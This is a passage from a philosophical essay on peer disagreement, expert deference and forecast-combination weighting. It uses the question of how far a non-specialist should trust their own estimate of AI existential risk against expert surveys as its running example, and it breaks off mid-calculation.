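In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly accepts that the equal weight view gives the right answer in some cases. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, their owners should trust neither reading over the other. But the owners have no evidence besides the readings, whereas two jurors who disagree about a verdict also have everything they heard in court.

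In Kelly's main case, two peers have the same evidence about some claim, and this evidence in fact supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that this makes the original evidence irrelevant once they have compared opinions. On his *total evidence view*, they should count the original evidence as well as both opinions. The opinions roughly cancel out and the evidence still supports 20%, so the right credence is below 50%.

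The objection is stronger when both people are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other says 90%. If they split the difference, they settle on 80%, which seems to be reasonable on the equal weight view. This could easily happen to two friends who have read the same alarming book about AI and misjudged its arguments in the same way. Kelly thinks a badly supported belief should not become reasonable so easily.

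Christensen replies that the equal weight view only covers how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and does not guarantee that the resulting belief is reasonable. The two friends have responded properly to each other but are still unreasonable, because they misjudged the book. Similarly, the person at 80% in Kelly's main case has a second reason to become less confident, which is that the evidence never supported 80%.

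Christensen thinks that the person who correctly said 20% should move to 50%, and compares this person to a volunteer in a drug trial. The volunteer has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. Anyone else looking at the same algebra problem can ignore the pill, but the volunteer cannot, even if the pill was a dummy and the algebra is perfect. Likewise, when two peers disagree, each has a reason to doubt their own reasoning, and an onlooker does not.

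Kelly has the better account of what the evidence supports, but it is hard to use as advice, because someone who misreads the evidence will feel the same as someone who reads it correctly, and both will conclude that it favours them. The total evidence view does give people a reason to return to the arguments after a disagreement instead of splitting the difference. It also means that the example reader's hundred hours could matter. Kelly grants that someone who knows only two experts' numbers can reasonably split the difference, but someone who has studied and understood the arguments has more to go on.

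*Steadfast* views allow people to keep their beliefs more or less unchanged when a peer disagrees. One argument for them is that the same evidence may permit more than one reasonable response. If 70% and 65% are both reasonable estimates, it is hard to see why two people who hold them should have to revise them.

Christensen tests this idea on two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives a 65% probability to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. It would be strange for the first doctor to admit that 35% is just as reasonable and then order the treatment anyway. The permissive argument is therefore more convincing for small differences than for large ones, and it gives little help to someone who says 40% when most experts say 5%.

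Steadfastness is easier to defend when a diner works out the bill on paper, checks it several times with a calculator, and gets $43 every time, but a friend who seems to have done the same announces $45. Most people think the diner should hardly lose confidence in $43. Critics of the independence principle say the diner's only reason for doubting the friend is the disputed answer itself.

Christensen argues instead that two people who check so carefully almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened. The diner knows that they themselves are not joking, lying or hallucinating, but cannot be as sure about the friend. This reasoning doesn't rely on the $43 answer, so it is consistent with the principle. But it does depend on a method so reliable that ordinary mistakes are ruled out, and nobody has such a method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

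### When people disagree about many linked questions

Most real disagreements involve many related questions, unlike a disagreement about a single sum. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, what rights are, and when doctors may withhold treatment from a dying infant. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she will not expect Beth to be as reliable as she is. She therefore does not regard Beth as a peer, and under the equal weight view she need not move her belief halfway towards Beth's.

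The obvious objection is that Ann is using one set of disputed beliefs to defend another. She could instead treat the whole cluster as one question and ask who is more likely to be right about it. Elga answers that if Ann set aside so much of her outlook, there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Christensen replies that Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the main arguments, which gives Ann some basis for judging her reliability. He thinks the pressure to compromise shrinks gradually as the area of disagreement grows, because there is less neutral ground for judging the other person.

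Disagreements about AI risk are more like this than like the restaurant bill. Someone who puts the risk at 40% and someone who puts it at 1% usually also disagree about how soon AI will surpass people, whether today's safety methods will keep working, and whether governments would act in time. On Elga's account, each could refuse to treat the other as a peer, and their two camps could do the same indefinitely. Elga points out that people rarely agree with their own camp about everything, and that the equal weight view still requires them to move their beliefs toward those of people who share most of their outlook. But each camp can still ignore the other, which is a serious weakness if the camp's shared outlook is wrong.

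A long string of disagreements can itself also be informative. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of facts, while the other 1% come from a hopeless publisher and are right about only 1%. Suppose someone is sure that their own almanac is a good one, and a stranger's almanac contradicts it on a claim that is either true or false. If almanacs err independently, the owner's confidence in the claim should fall from 98% to about 60%.

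If the two almanacs then disagree about a second, unrelated claim, the owner's confidence in the first goes back up to about 93%. Two good almanacs would hardly ever disagree twice in a row, so the stranger probably has a bad one.

This result holds only if the owner is sure that the bad almanac is not their own. A meteorologist might reasonably be sure of this when a stranger disputes everything in a seminar. A non-specialist who disagrees with one AI researcher after another has much less reason to be sure, and if the researchers agree with each other on the points in question, the bad almanac is probably the non-specialist's.

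### Whether an authority's judgement should replace one's own

Under Elga's rule, which also covers superiors, someone who expects a specialist to be right in 80% of their disagreements should assign 80% probability to the specialist's answer when they disagree. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, building on Joseph Raz's work on political authority, recommends more deference. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* explains and criticises their view, called *preemption*. On this view, an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, much as a driver who accepts the law stops at a red light without considering how much of a hurry they are in.

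Raz's argument for preemption is about how often people end up being right. Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 70% correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, the results would on average be:

| | Authority right | Authority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson right | 63 | 7 |
| Layperson wrong | 27 | 3 |

If the layperson always follows the authority, they will be right 90 times. They disagree on 34 questions, and the authority is right about 27 of them. If the layperson sticks to their own answer in a random half of those disagreements, their score falls to 80. The layperson therefore does worse by giving the authority "extra weight" but sometimes overruling it than by always following it.

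Zagzebski compares this to experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62% of the time.

The argument fails if the layperson can tell which disagreements are the exceptions. Suppose the layperson feels certain in six disagreements and is right in four of them. By overruling the authority only in those six, they gain four correct answers and lose two, which brings their score to 92. Lackey makes the same point by recommending that people follow an authority except when its answer is highly doubtful. Raz explicitly assumes that the layperson has no further relevant information, so his argument does not really conflict with this.

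These exceptions help, though, only if the layperson is right in more than half of the cases in which they overrule the authority. In the table, they are right in only about a fifth of all disagreements, so feeling certain has to be a very good sign of being right.

Preemption also works less well for probabilities than for yes-or-no answers. In the table, the authority is right in 63 of the 66 cases where the layperson agrees, or 95%, but in only 27 of the 34 where the layperson disagrees, or 79%. Someone who always adopts the authority's answer with 90% confidence ignores that difference. The layperson's opinion never changes which answer is more likely, only how likely it is. The difference shrinks if the two tend to make the same mistakes, as people who have learned from the same books may well do. Since the example reader wants a probability, even a clearly superior panel would not make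 the reader's own judgement worthless.

Applying Raz's argument to existential risk raises a more basic difficulty. The argument starts from a range of cases in which the layperson is known to be wrong more often than the authority. A patient can have good evidence of that about a doctor, but nobody has it about people who estimate the chance of human extinction. The argument does have some force on the question of how AI models work, because AI researchers are surely more reliable about that than the reader.

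### Experts as advisers

Lackey's main objection to preemption is that it leaves people unable to recognise when an authority is badly wrong. If someone trusts a pastor on moral questions and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, then under preemption the pastor's word should replace all the evidence that person has to the contrary.

Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can lead someone to stop regarding its source as an authority. A patient prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, for example, would stop trusting the doctor. Lackey replies that the patient can only see that the prescription is outrageous by weighing it against other things they know, which preemption forbids. Members of a cult may never notice anything wrong, because everything they would use to judge their leader came from the cult.

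Raz's argument also doesn't show that anyone has to set their own reasons aside. As Lackey notes, a person could keep weighing everything but give the expert so much weight that the expert always wins. They would be right as often as someone who relied on preemption, and if they later lost faith in the expert, they would have more left to reason with. Someone who has adopted the panel's 5% without learning any of the arguments has a similar problem when a surprising new AI system comes out, because they have no idea whether it should raise or lower the number.

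Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers instead, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses for both sides and weigh that evidence with everything else they have heard. An adviser should be able to explain a conclusion and answer questions about it. Lackey describes an oncologist who has not seen a patient's test results and, relying only on a competent colleague's word, tells him that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is true, but cannot give the patient the explanation and answers he needs from an expert.

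One objection is that complete novices have nothing to weigh. A juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue can only take the forensic scientist's word. Lackey answers that the juror may still have evidence that the scientist is reliable, and so can give the testimony enormous weight. In such cases the juror should believe the same thing under the adviser model and preemption. The two views differ only over what the juror should believe if the scientist said something absurd.

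Elga similarly thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. Someone who trusts a weather forecaster will believe a forecast of snow, but if she predicts a rain of eggplants, they will conclude that something is wrong with her. Elga also explains what to do with information that an expert lacks. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance and doesn't know that her listener has been seeding the clouds. The listener should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding.

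The reader from the DNA company, who knows how carefully such firms check their customers, can use the same method. They can ask how much the panel would change its estimate if it had seen those checks, instead of choosing between the panel's estimate and their own. The change might be only a point or two.

Preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace all of a non-specialist's other evidence, gives no clear guidance when authorities disagree. If one leading researcher puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, the non-specialist cannot adopt both estimates. Lackey points out that preferring the better supported one would already involve weighing evidence.

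A defender could treat the median of a whole group as the authority. That works for a single panel, but the reader still has to use some judgement of their own to choose between the AI researchers and the much more worried safety leaders.

The adviser model works better, because each expert who disagrees supplies another set of arguments to weigh. Lackey adds that even when people can't tell which expert is more reliable, they can tell who explains the issues more clearly and takes their concerns more seriously. Lackey is right, and judging experts this way will help the reader understand the subject. But it is a much weaker way to choose a number, because a patient and open-minded expert can explain a mistaken theory clearly.

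People also have a reason to keep forming their own views even if they end up deferring. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust imagines a jury of 99 people who vote without consulting each other. If each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Every juror should therefore trust the majority over their own opinion. But if they had all copied the first juror, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. A survey of AI researchers is likewise more informative if respondents report their own views rather than what they believe the consensus to be.

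### Whether conciliation defeats itself

Philosophers call the equal weight view and its relatives *conciliatory*, because they require people to become less confident when their peers disagree. Many philosophers reject these views. Even Justin (2025), who defends them in *More hope for conciliationism*, says that they have received largely negative attention over the years. If people should become less confident of whatever their peers dispute, then people who hold conciliatory views should become less confident of those views. Dixon (2024) makes this objection in *No hope for conciliationism*, and in an earlier version of the paper concludes that philosophers should abandon the view if it is almost certainly hopeless.

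Elga's *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010) agrees that a fully general conciliatory view refutes itself and proposes an exception. People should give ground on most disputed matters, but not on the correct way to respond to disagreement. Elga compares this to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, rating itself the best consumer magazine. The magazine can't present its toaster ratings as good advice while also telling people that a rival with different ratings gives better advice, even if readers complain that it is making a special exception for itself.

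That shows why a rule might have to endorse itself, but not why anyone should be so sure of it. Philosophers reach a theory of disagreement through much the same kind of thinking that leads them to their other disputed theories. Christensen's *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026), an article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, rejects the exception for this reason and looks for another solution.

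The article begins with *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. The standard example is oxygen deprivation, which causes people to make mistakes while feeling clear-headed. Someone who finishes a calculation and then learns that the room is short of oxygen should trust the answer less, even if every step still looks right. Such evidence can arise without disagreement, as it did for the doctoral student who noticed that their estimate of AI risk kept changing with whatever they were reading.

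Disagreement within a field can also be higher-order evidence. Christensen cites an analysis of a 2020 survey of philosophers, which found that two philosophers picked at random would probably disagree on about half of its 100 questions. A philosopher who is confident of being right about most of the questions must believe that they are either extremely lucky or exceptionally talented. Estimates of existential risk are similarly scattered, and anyone who is very sure of one estimate should be able to explain why they got it right when so many informed people did not.

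To answer the self-undermining objection, Christensen imagines a philosophy student called Modini, who lowers her confidence when better-qualified people disagree with her. Some senior students tell her that this is irrational, and that rational people trust their own minds whatever anyone else thinks. They know more philosophy than she does, so she comes to think they are probably right. But she still adjusts her other beliefs as before. She now forms beliefs in a way that she herself considers irrational, which many philosophers regard as incoherent.

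One defence of Modini is that she cares more about being accurate than about being rational. Christensen likes this answer but thinks it fails in some cases, because philosophers also disagree about what makes a probability accurate. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If error is measured by plain distance from the truth, the expected error is 0.48 for a 60% credence in heads and 0.40 for a 100% credence, so certainty looks more accurate. If the distances are squared, as most specialists prefer, the expected errors are 0.24 and 0.40, and 60% looks more accurate. But people who have never heard of either measure can see that 60% is the sensible credence, so reasonable belief can't depend on having the right theory of accuracy.

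Christensen's own answer is simpler. Evidence that a belief is irrational usually matters because it is also evidence of something that tends to produce false beliefs, such as tiredness, bias or lack of oxygen. The senior students gave Modini a reason to think that her modest beliefs break a rule of rationality, but no reason to think that her unaided judgement is more reliable than before. She can therefore accept their theory and still have no cause to change her other beliefs.

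This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't establish that conciliation is true or how far anyone should move. Christensen has acknowledged elsewhere that neither side has an exact rule for that. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he also admitted suspecting that he was "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

*Epistemic modesty*, a 2017 blog post, raises the related worry that someone who allows for possible flaws in their reasoning should then allow for flaws in that allowance, and so on until they believe hardly anything. (The post appeared days after Gregory Lewis made a better-known case for following expert consensus.) The regress is less of a problem if each correction is much smaller than the one before, but the author doubts that the corrections can stay small.

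It is unclear whether someone who doubts their own estimate of existential risk should raise or lower it. Moving to 50% would make the example reader, who is at 40%, more alarmed, and would raise a researcher's estimate of 5% tenfold. A person who doubts their own estimate needs another number to move towards, and the estimates of other informed people are the natural source.

The self-undermining objection therefore does little to help the example reader defend the 40%. Even if philosophers showed that conciliation was false, the researchers would still know more about AI than the reader, and that would still be evidence about whose judgement to trust.

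## Whether to follow an idealised expert consensus almost always

If specialists' greater knowledge is a reason to trust their judgement, a non-specialist could simply believe whatever the specialists believe. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a former doctor then researching biological risks, came close to recommending this in his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that in virtually all cases the views of a person's peers and superiors should mostly determine how confident that person is in a claim. The person's own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's, or about 1% of the total among a hundred peers.

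Lewis calls this the strong form of modesty. Almost everyone accepts a weaker form. Someone who thinks the rubbish goes out on Thursday, but sees on Tuesday that all the neighbours have put their bins out, will probably conclude that they have the wrong day. Lewis thinks people should treat economics, politics and philosophy in much the same way.

### Why one's own view might count for so little

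Lewis starts from the same symmetry as the equal weight view and adds an outside observer. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, but after a full discussion Adam thinks a tree is 80% likely to be an oak and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, should say 60%. Adam also knows that they are equally reliable, so he should say 60% too.

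Adam might protest that he has studied the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already includes what he makes of the leaves. If he nudges the 60% upwards because they still look convincing, he counts them twice. (Kelly, who thinks the original evidence still counts after a disagreement, would not accept this.)

The case for following a consensus is stronger when the group is larger. If people's guesses at the number of sweets in a jar scatter around the truth, the error in the average of 10 guesses is about a third as large as the error in a typical single guess. With 100 guesses, it is about a tenth as large. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If a thousand AI researchers all underestimate the same danger for the same reason, averaging their estimates will not correct the mistake.

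To explain deference to epistemic superiors, Lewis compares the non-specialist to a sundial and the specialist to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns practically nothing more about the time from the sundial. The comparison seems fair for a question about how neural networks work. But nobody has shown that any group is that reliable at estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the groups' estimates are far apart.

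Lewis also responds to people who think their reading entitles them to join the debate. Suppose economists are split into camps, and an amateur joins one after several months of study. An outsider who heard about this would hardly change their mind about which camp was right. The amateur shouldn't either, because being the amateur in question doesn't change the evidence. The same argument would apply to the example reader's 100 hours on AI risk.

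An argument that seems decisive to a non-specialist may be one that experts already know and still disagree about. For instance, after an introductory economics course, it can seem obvious that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. But Lewis cites a poll in which 38 leading economists, all of whom know the introductory argument, were about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would hurt the employment of low-skilled workers. This point is weaker for AI risk. Many of the AI researchers in Field's survey did not know the vocabulary of AI safety, so a reader cannot assume that every expert has considered a given argument and rejected it.

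If the experts have missed something, Lewis, like Elga, recommends guessing what they would think if they knew it. He would then discount that guess, because people tend to overrate their own discoveries. One way to test the discovery is for the dissenter and a sceptic to hire an expert to read the argument and bet on the result. If the expert's view shifts substantially, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the dissenter pays it.

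### What "idealised" adds, and what it lets back in

Lewis wants people to allow for differences in experts' reliability and bias rather than simply count opinions. He imagines a population of perfect judges who all hold the correct credence on a question. Overnight, each loses some knowledge or reasoning ability and picks up some biases. They wake up with different credences, and nobody remembers the original. To recover it, they should compare their new credences. If they are all about equally impaired and their credences are evenly scattered, the middle is the best guess. If the least impaired have higher credences than the rest, the original was probably higher still. If one group has an obvious bias, the others should correct for it first.

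An idealised consensus is the result of doing this with real experts, so it can differ from what any of them believes. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of machines smarter than people gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the others. Someone who takes that as a sign of better judgement might settle a little above the median of 5%, while someone who thinks worried people just spend more time on the subject would stay at 5%.

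Idealising the consensus leaves a lot to the judgement of the person doing it. Lewis gives the example of whether God exists, to which most people say yes, most philosophers say no, and most philosophers of religion say yes. Lewis largely discounts the philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to take up the subject, and arrives at a credence of about 10% that God exists. Anyone who accepts that correction should also be ready to discount AI safety researchers, who select themselves in a similar way, or have a reason for treating the two groups differently.

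Lewis discussed this problem on stage in 2018 with Oliver Habryka, who works on the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka agreed that other people's opinions are important evidence but thought a simple rule of following experts would often go wrong. Lewis admitted that people can "gerrymander" who counts as an expert until they get the answer they wanted.

Outsiders have some ways to check which experts to trust. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that no bomb could be vastly more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb knew that one could. An observer who couldn't follow the physics could still have asked which group changed its mind when the two talked, or what a third party with access to both decided. The American and German governments both acted as if the physicists might be right.

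For AI, the first check gives a mixed result. Hinton became worried after decades of working on neural networks. But many people who were already worried about AI no longer expect a very sudden leap to superhuman ability, which was central to the early arguments.

Lewis concedes that all this sorting begins to look like the reasoning modesty was meant to replace. He thinks the sorting is still usually quicker and more accurate than studying the subject itself. That is plausible for the bomb, but with AI risk a person can hardly decide whether computer scientists are the right experts without some view of how a catastrophe would happen.

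### When nobody gains by being right

In the same year, Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book against modesty. In its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he describes one case in which he is as modest as Lewis recommends. He would never back his own judgement against the stock market on what a large company's shares will be worth in a few months, because thousands of well-equipped people are looking for errors in that price. Whoever finds one can make a fortune, and their trading corrects the error.

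A central bank, by contrast, can keep making a mistake for years even if plenty of people know about it. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was costing the country trillions of dollars by creating far too little money. A friend he calls John asked how someone with no training in economics could know that. Yudkowsky answered that he had read economics bloggers who had been right before and whose reasoning made sense to him. He also saw no reason to expect the bank to get it right. Only its own committee could change the policy, and the members would get no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who spotted the mistake couldn't profit from it either, because share prices already reflected it.

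In 2013 the Bank of Japan changed course under a new governor and began creating huge amounts of money. Yudkowsky reports that Japan's economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3% after inflation, and he treats this as a test he passed. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted the example. He thought a blogger could well be right and the bank wrong in such a case, because insiders who agreed with the blogger would find it hard to act.

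Matthew Barnett later checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. Apart from the fall during the global recession, Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013. It grew by about 2% that year, with no clear change in the trend afterwards. Until at least 2022, the bank failed to produce the lasting inflation it wanted. Barnett doesn't think the new policy was a mistake, and it may have helped if growth would otherwise have slowed. But the figures do not confirm that Yudkowsky had spotted an error worth trillions. He may have picked the right economists and still misjudged how much their advice would achieve, which is an easy mistake for a non-specialist.

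It is also debatable whether an amateur overruled the experts here. As Yudkowsky mentions, Nobel laureates had criticised the bank's policy too. He had sided with one group of economists against another, and a modest person has to make the same kind of choice.

Another of his examples is stronger. His wife had severe winter depression that an ordinary light box didn't relieve, so he hung 130 bright bulbs around their home for about $600. Two winters later she seemed to be over the worst of it. He had found no study of the idea, but he didn't need to be confident that it would work, because trying it was cheap and he would soon see the result, whereas nobody can test an estimate of existential risk that way.

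Yudkowsky's reasoning about incentives fits AI risk. Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. AI researchers build their careers on making systems work, and they face no penalty for answering a survey question about catastrophe carelessly. So it would not be very surprising if their 5% estimate were badly wrong.

Yudkowsky had faced a version of this problem. Before 2015, hardly any academics worked on alignment, and he could have inferred that there was nothing useful to do. Interest has grown greatly since then, so he was probably right not to draw that inference. But poor incentives don't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, and safety researchers and the example reader aren't paid for accurate estimates of extinction risk either.

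### Whether dissenters can pick their battles

Lewis asks people who find fault with the experts, "How are you better?" Economists may be politically biased, but so are amateur economists, who also know less economics. Drug companies have bad incentives, but it is still easier to get a drug approved if it works. If professional philosophers were hopeless on some question, there might be other thoughtful people who have studied it for years and also disagree with the dissenter. Lewis adds that most cranks can explain why the mainstream ignores them. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), agrees with Yudkowsky that prestigious institutions often have harmful incentives, but says that people who claim to detect such problems should have decent evidence about their own abilities.

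Stories of vindicated dissenters are weak evidence, because people remember the successes. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each reject the expert view on three separate questions, with a 10% chance of being right each time. On average, one of them will be right all three times by luck. That person will seem to have exceptional judgement, and few people will hear about the rest.

Lewis has looked at people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong. He thinks they beat chance but are still wrong more often than right, a bit like start-up investors. He recommends that they keep investigating their unusual ideas while still betting on the consensus. He gives no figures, so this is only one observer's impression, but Yudkowsky's favourite example does little to contradict it.

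Yudkowsky also suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because of emotions about status. He argues that many people are excessively afraid of failing in public, and that many are offended when others seem to claim more status than they have earned. He points out that people who aim unusually high are often accused of overconfidence, while hardly anyone is accused of underconfidence for aiming too low, although both are errors. He grants that a dubious motive for a view doesn't make the view false. People who reject modesty can also be suspected of dubious motives. The Slate Star Codex blog's *Book Review* (2017) describes his book as, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". Still, someone who lowers their estimate from 40% to 5% because a high number is embarrassing has not learned anything from the experts.

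In the 2018 discussion, Lewis and Habryka tried to find out exactly where they disagreed. Habryka imagined someone who reads about Iraq online and concludes that, contrary to what the CIA says, it has no weapons of mass destruction. He would give someone he didn't know well perhaps a 20 or 30% chance of being right, and would take a friend with good methods much more seriously. Lewis would give the opinion almost no weight, because experts had spent far longer on the question. He argued that since a stranger's two hours of searching shouldn't change anyone's mind, one's own two hours shouldn't either.

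Much of their disagreement was about how far good reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Habryka compared a traditional builder, who has put up many buildings by trial and error, with a physicist who has seen only one go up but understands the forces in it. He would trust the physicist with the next building. He doubted that the average professor of international relations has a comparable grasp of probability. Lewis doubted that Habryka's friends were so much better, and asked to see their record of predictions. He said he would take their community's views much more seriously if it turned out to be full of superforecasters.

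Lewis was right to ask for the track record. People remember the Iraq case because the CIA was wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often friends with a search engine are right. But Habryka's contrast with mathematics is a good one. An amateur who claims to have overturned an established theorem is almost certainly mistaken, because mathematicians have methods that have worked again and again. No group has shown that its methods work nearly as reliably for international politics or existential risk.

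Habryka also worried that modesty hinders people who are still learning. A student who accepts a strange axiom because mathematicians accept it will learn less than one who argues that it can't possibly be true. Lewis had no objection to arguing this way, provided that people keep the independent impression they argue from separate from their all-things-considered credence. But he complained that when he asks people what they would say with a gun to their head, they usually repeat what they have just been arguing.

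### Deferring to one pioneer

Some people who defer on AI risk follow a single person. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die from AI, and the post frightened many readers. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, replied that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject at length.

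The argument rests on Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to make the decisive breakthrough. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel warned that he had cherry-picked these cases and that a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

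After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should either have properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or have presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining how he chose his examples. He had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old documents, then used the first cases that came to mind. He still thought they showed a strong tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also maintained that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, because overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early.

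Yudkowsky has erred in the other direction too. He mentions in the Bank of Japan chapter that John won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected. A few predictions chosen by a critic or an admirer are a poor substitute for a complete record.

A critic who replied under the post argued that anyone doing original work will have a mixed record, and that other researchers have cleaner records largely because they made no bold claims or only repeated estimates that already took everyone else's opinion into account. The critic would correct Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence but still give his ideas a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving accurate probabilities are different things. That seems right, so Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read him first, but a much weaker reason to adopt his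 figure when choosing between 5% and 99%.

Garfinkel suggested instead giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He added that this average may overstate the risk because of who chooses to think about the subject. In 2022, his own estimate of the risk this century was in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

### When the expert groups are far apart

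In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, the doctoral student who couldn't identify the real experts concluded that arguments about AI itself would hardly change their mind without an explanation of why the experts on the other side had failed to consider those arguments properly. The student wanted to hear first why one group deserved more trust than another. Another member of Yudkowsky's institute agreeing with him would count for little, but it would help to hear from an expert who had clearly considered the opposing case, especially one who disagreed with their own close colleagues.

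The student also looked for points that experts concede to the other side, and found that many sceptics accept a good deal of what worried researchers say. This method is useful because people seldom concede a point that hurts their case unless they find it convincing. But a person needs some knowledge of AI to recognise which concessions matter, or to tell whether someone has really considered an argument.

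When experts are divided, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer. He calls this a "counsel of despair" and asks what hope anyone has of succeeding where so many better-informed people have failed to agree. That advice is clear enough for a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't give the example reader a probability. The median estimate is 5% among AI researchers and 25% among AI safety leaders (whose question also covered other causes). Weighting the two groups equally produces 15%. Giving the researchers four times the weight of the safety leaders produces 9%, and the reverse produces 21%.

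Adding the reader's own estimate of 40% to the 59 published answers from the safety leaders would raise the mean only from 34% to about 34.1%, but the reader's opinion about which group to trust can move the answer by 12 points or more. So even under strong modesty, the reader's judgement has a large influence, and 100 hours of reading may have improved it.

Lewis offers a compromise for difficult cases, in which people take the strength of each consideration from experts but work out for themselves how the considerations fit together. Suppose the reader estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at roughly 40% by multiplying the probabilities of the three steps in the common account, the last being an 80% chance that society fails to stop the damage. If specialists in how governments respond to disasters put that last step at 30%, the reader's total would fall to about 14%. This method draws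 on more kinds of expertise than any single survey, but it still depends on the reader having divided the problem sensibly and included every important route to catastrophe.

A strongly modest reader would probably settle on an estimate between 5% and 25% and be ready to move a long way within that range. Some safety leaders give 40% or more, but the reader can't prefer them just because they agree with the reader's own assessment. The reader could still say that the arguments seem to support 40% and keep looking for why most experts disagree.

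## Calculating the weight of one's own judgement

Under Lewis's strong modesty, a person's own view counts as much as any one peer's, and a non-specialist's view counts for practically nothing beside a real specialist's. Forecasters have a formula that covers the cases in between. Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) credits Reid and, separately, Bates and Granger with developing the first general model of this kind in the late 1960s. To apply the formula to the example reader, one needs to know how far off the reader and the panel each usually are, and how much their mistakes overlap. Nobody knows these figures for existential risk, but one can work out what they would have to be for the reader's 40% to make much difference.

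### The formula

Call the reader's typical error *s* and the panel's *e*. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Assume for now that neither is biased, so that over many similar questions each one's errors average out to zero. If the reader gives their own estimate a weight of *w* and the panel's a weight of 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

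w²s² + (1 − w)²e² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s·e

The first term is the error that comes from the reader, and the second is what remains of the panel's. The third makes the total larger if the two tend to be wrong in the same direction. Plotted against *w*, the total is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

w = (e² − r·s·e) / (s² + e² − 2·r·s·e)

When the errors are unrelated, this simplifies to e² / (s² + e²). Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the simpler formula for someone who makes an estimate and then hears an adviser's. If the person's average squared error is three times the adviser's, the adviser's estimate should get 75% of the weight. Bednarik and Schultze add that people should never completely ignore either estimate as long as both contain some error, which is true when the errors are unrelated but can fail when they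 overlap.

### The reader's 40% and the panel's 5%

A probability estimate can be wrong even if nobody ever learns the outcome. The right estimate here is the one a flawless reasoner would give on today's evidence.

The calculation works better in log-odds than in percentages because evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the natural logarithm of 1/19 is −2.94. A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, which is −0.41. Evidence that doubles the odds adds 0.69, whether the person started at 1% or at 40%.

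Suppose the panel's typical error is 1 and the reader's is 2. An error of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, and an error of 2 does so by about 7.4. If the right answer were 5%, these errors would put the panel at 2% or 13%, and the reader at 0.7% or 28%.

With unrelated errors, the reader's weight is 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.2. The two estimates are 2.54 apart in log-odds, and a fifth of that is 0.51. Adding this to the panel's −2.94 gives −2.44, or about 8%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the weight drops to 0.125 and the answer to about 6.7%. At a correlation of 0.5, the weight is zero and the reader should say 5%, as they would under preemption.

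The 40% has to be the reader's independent impression, or the calculation would count the experts twice.

All of these error figures are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them:

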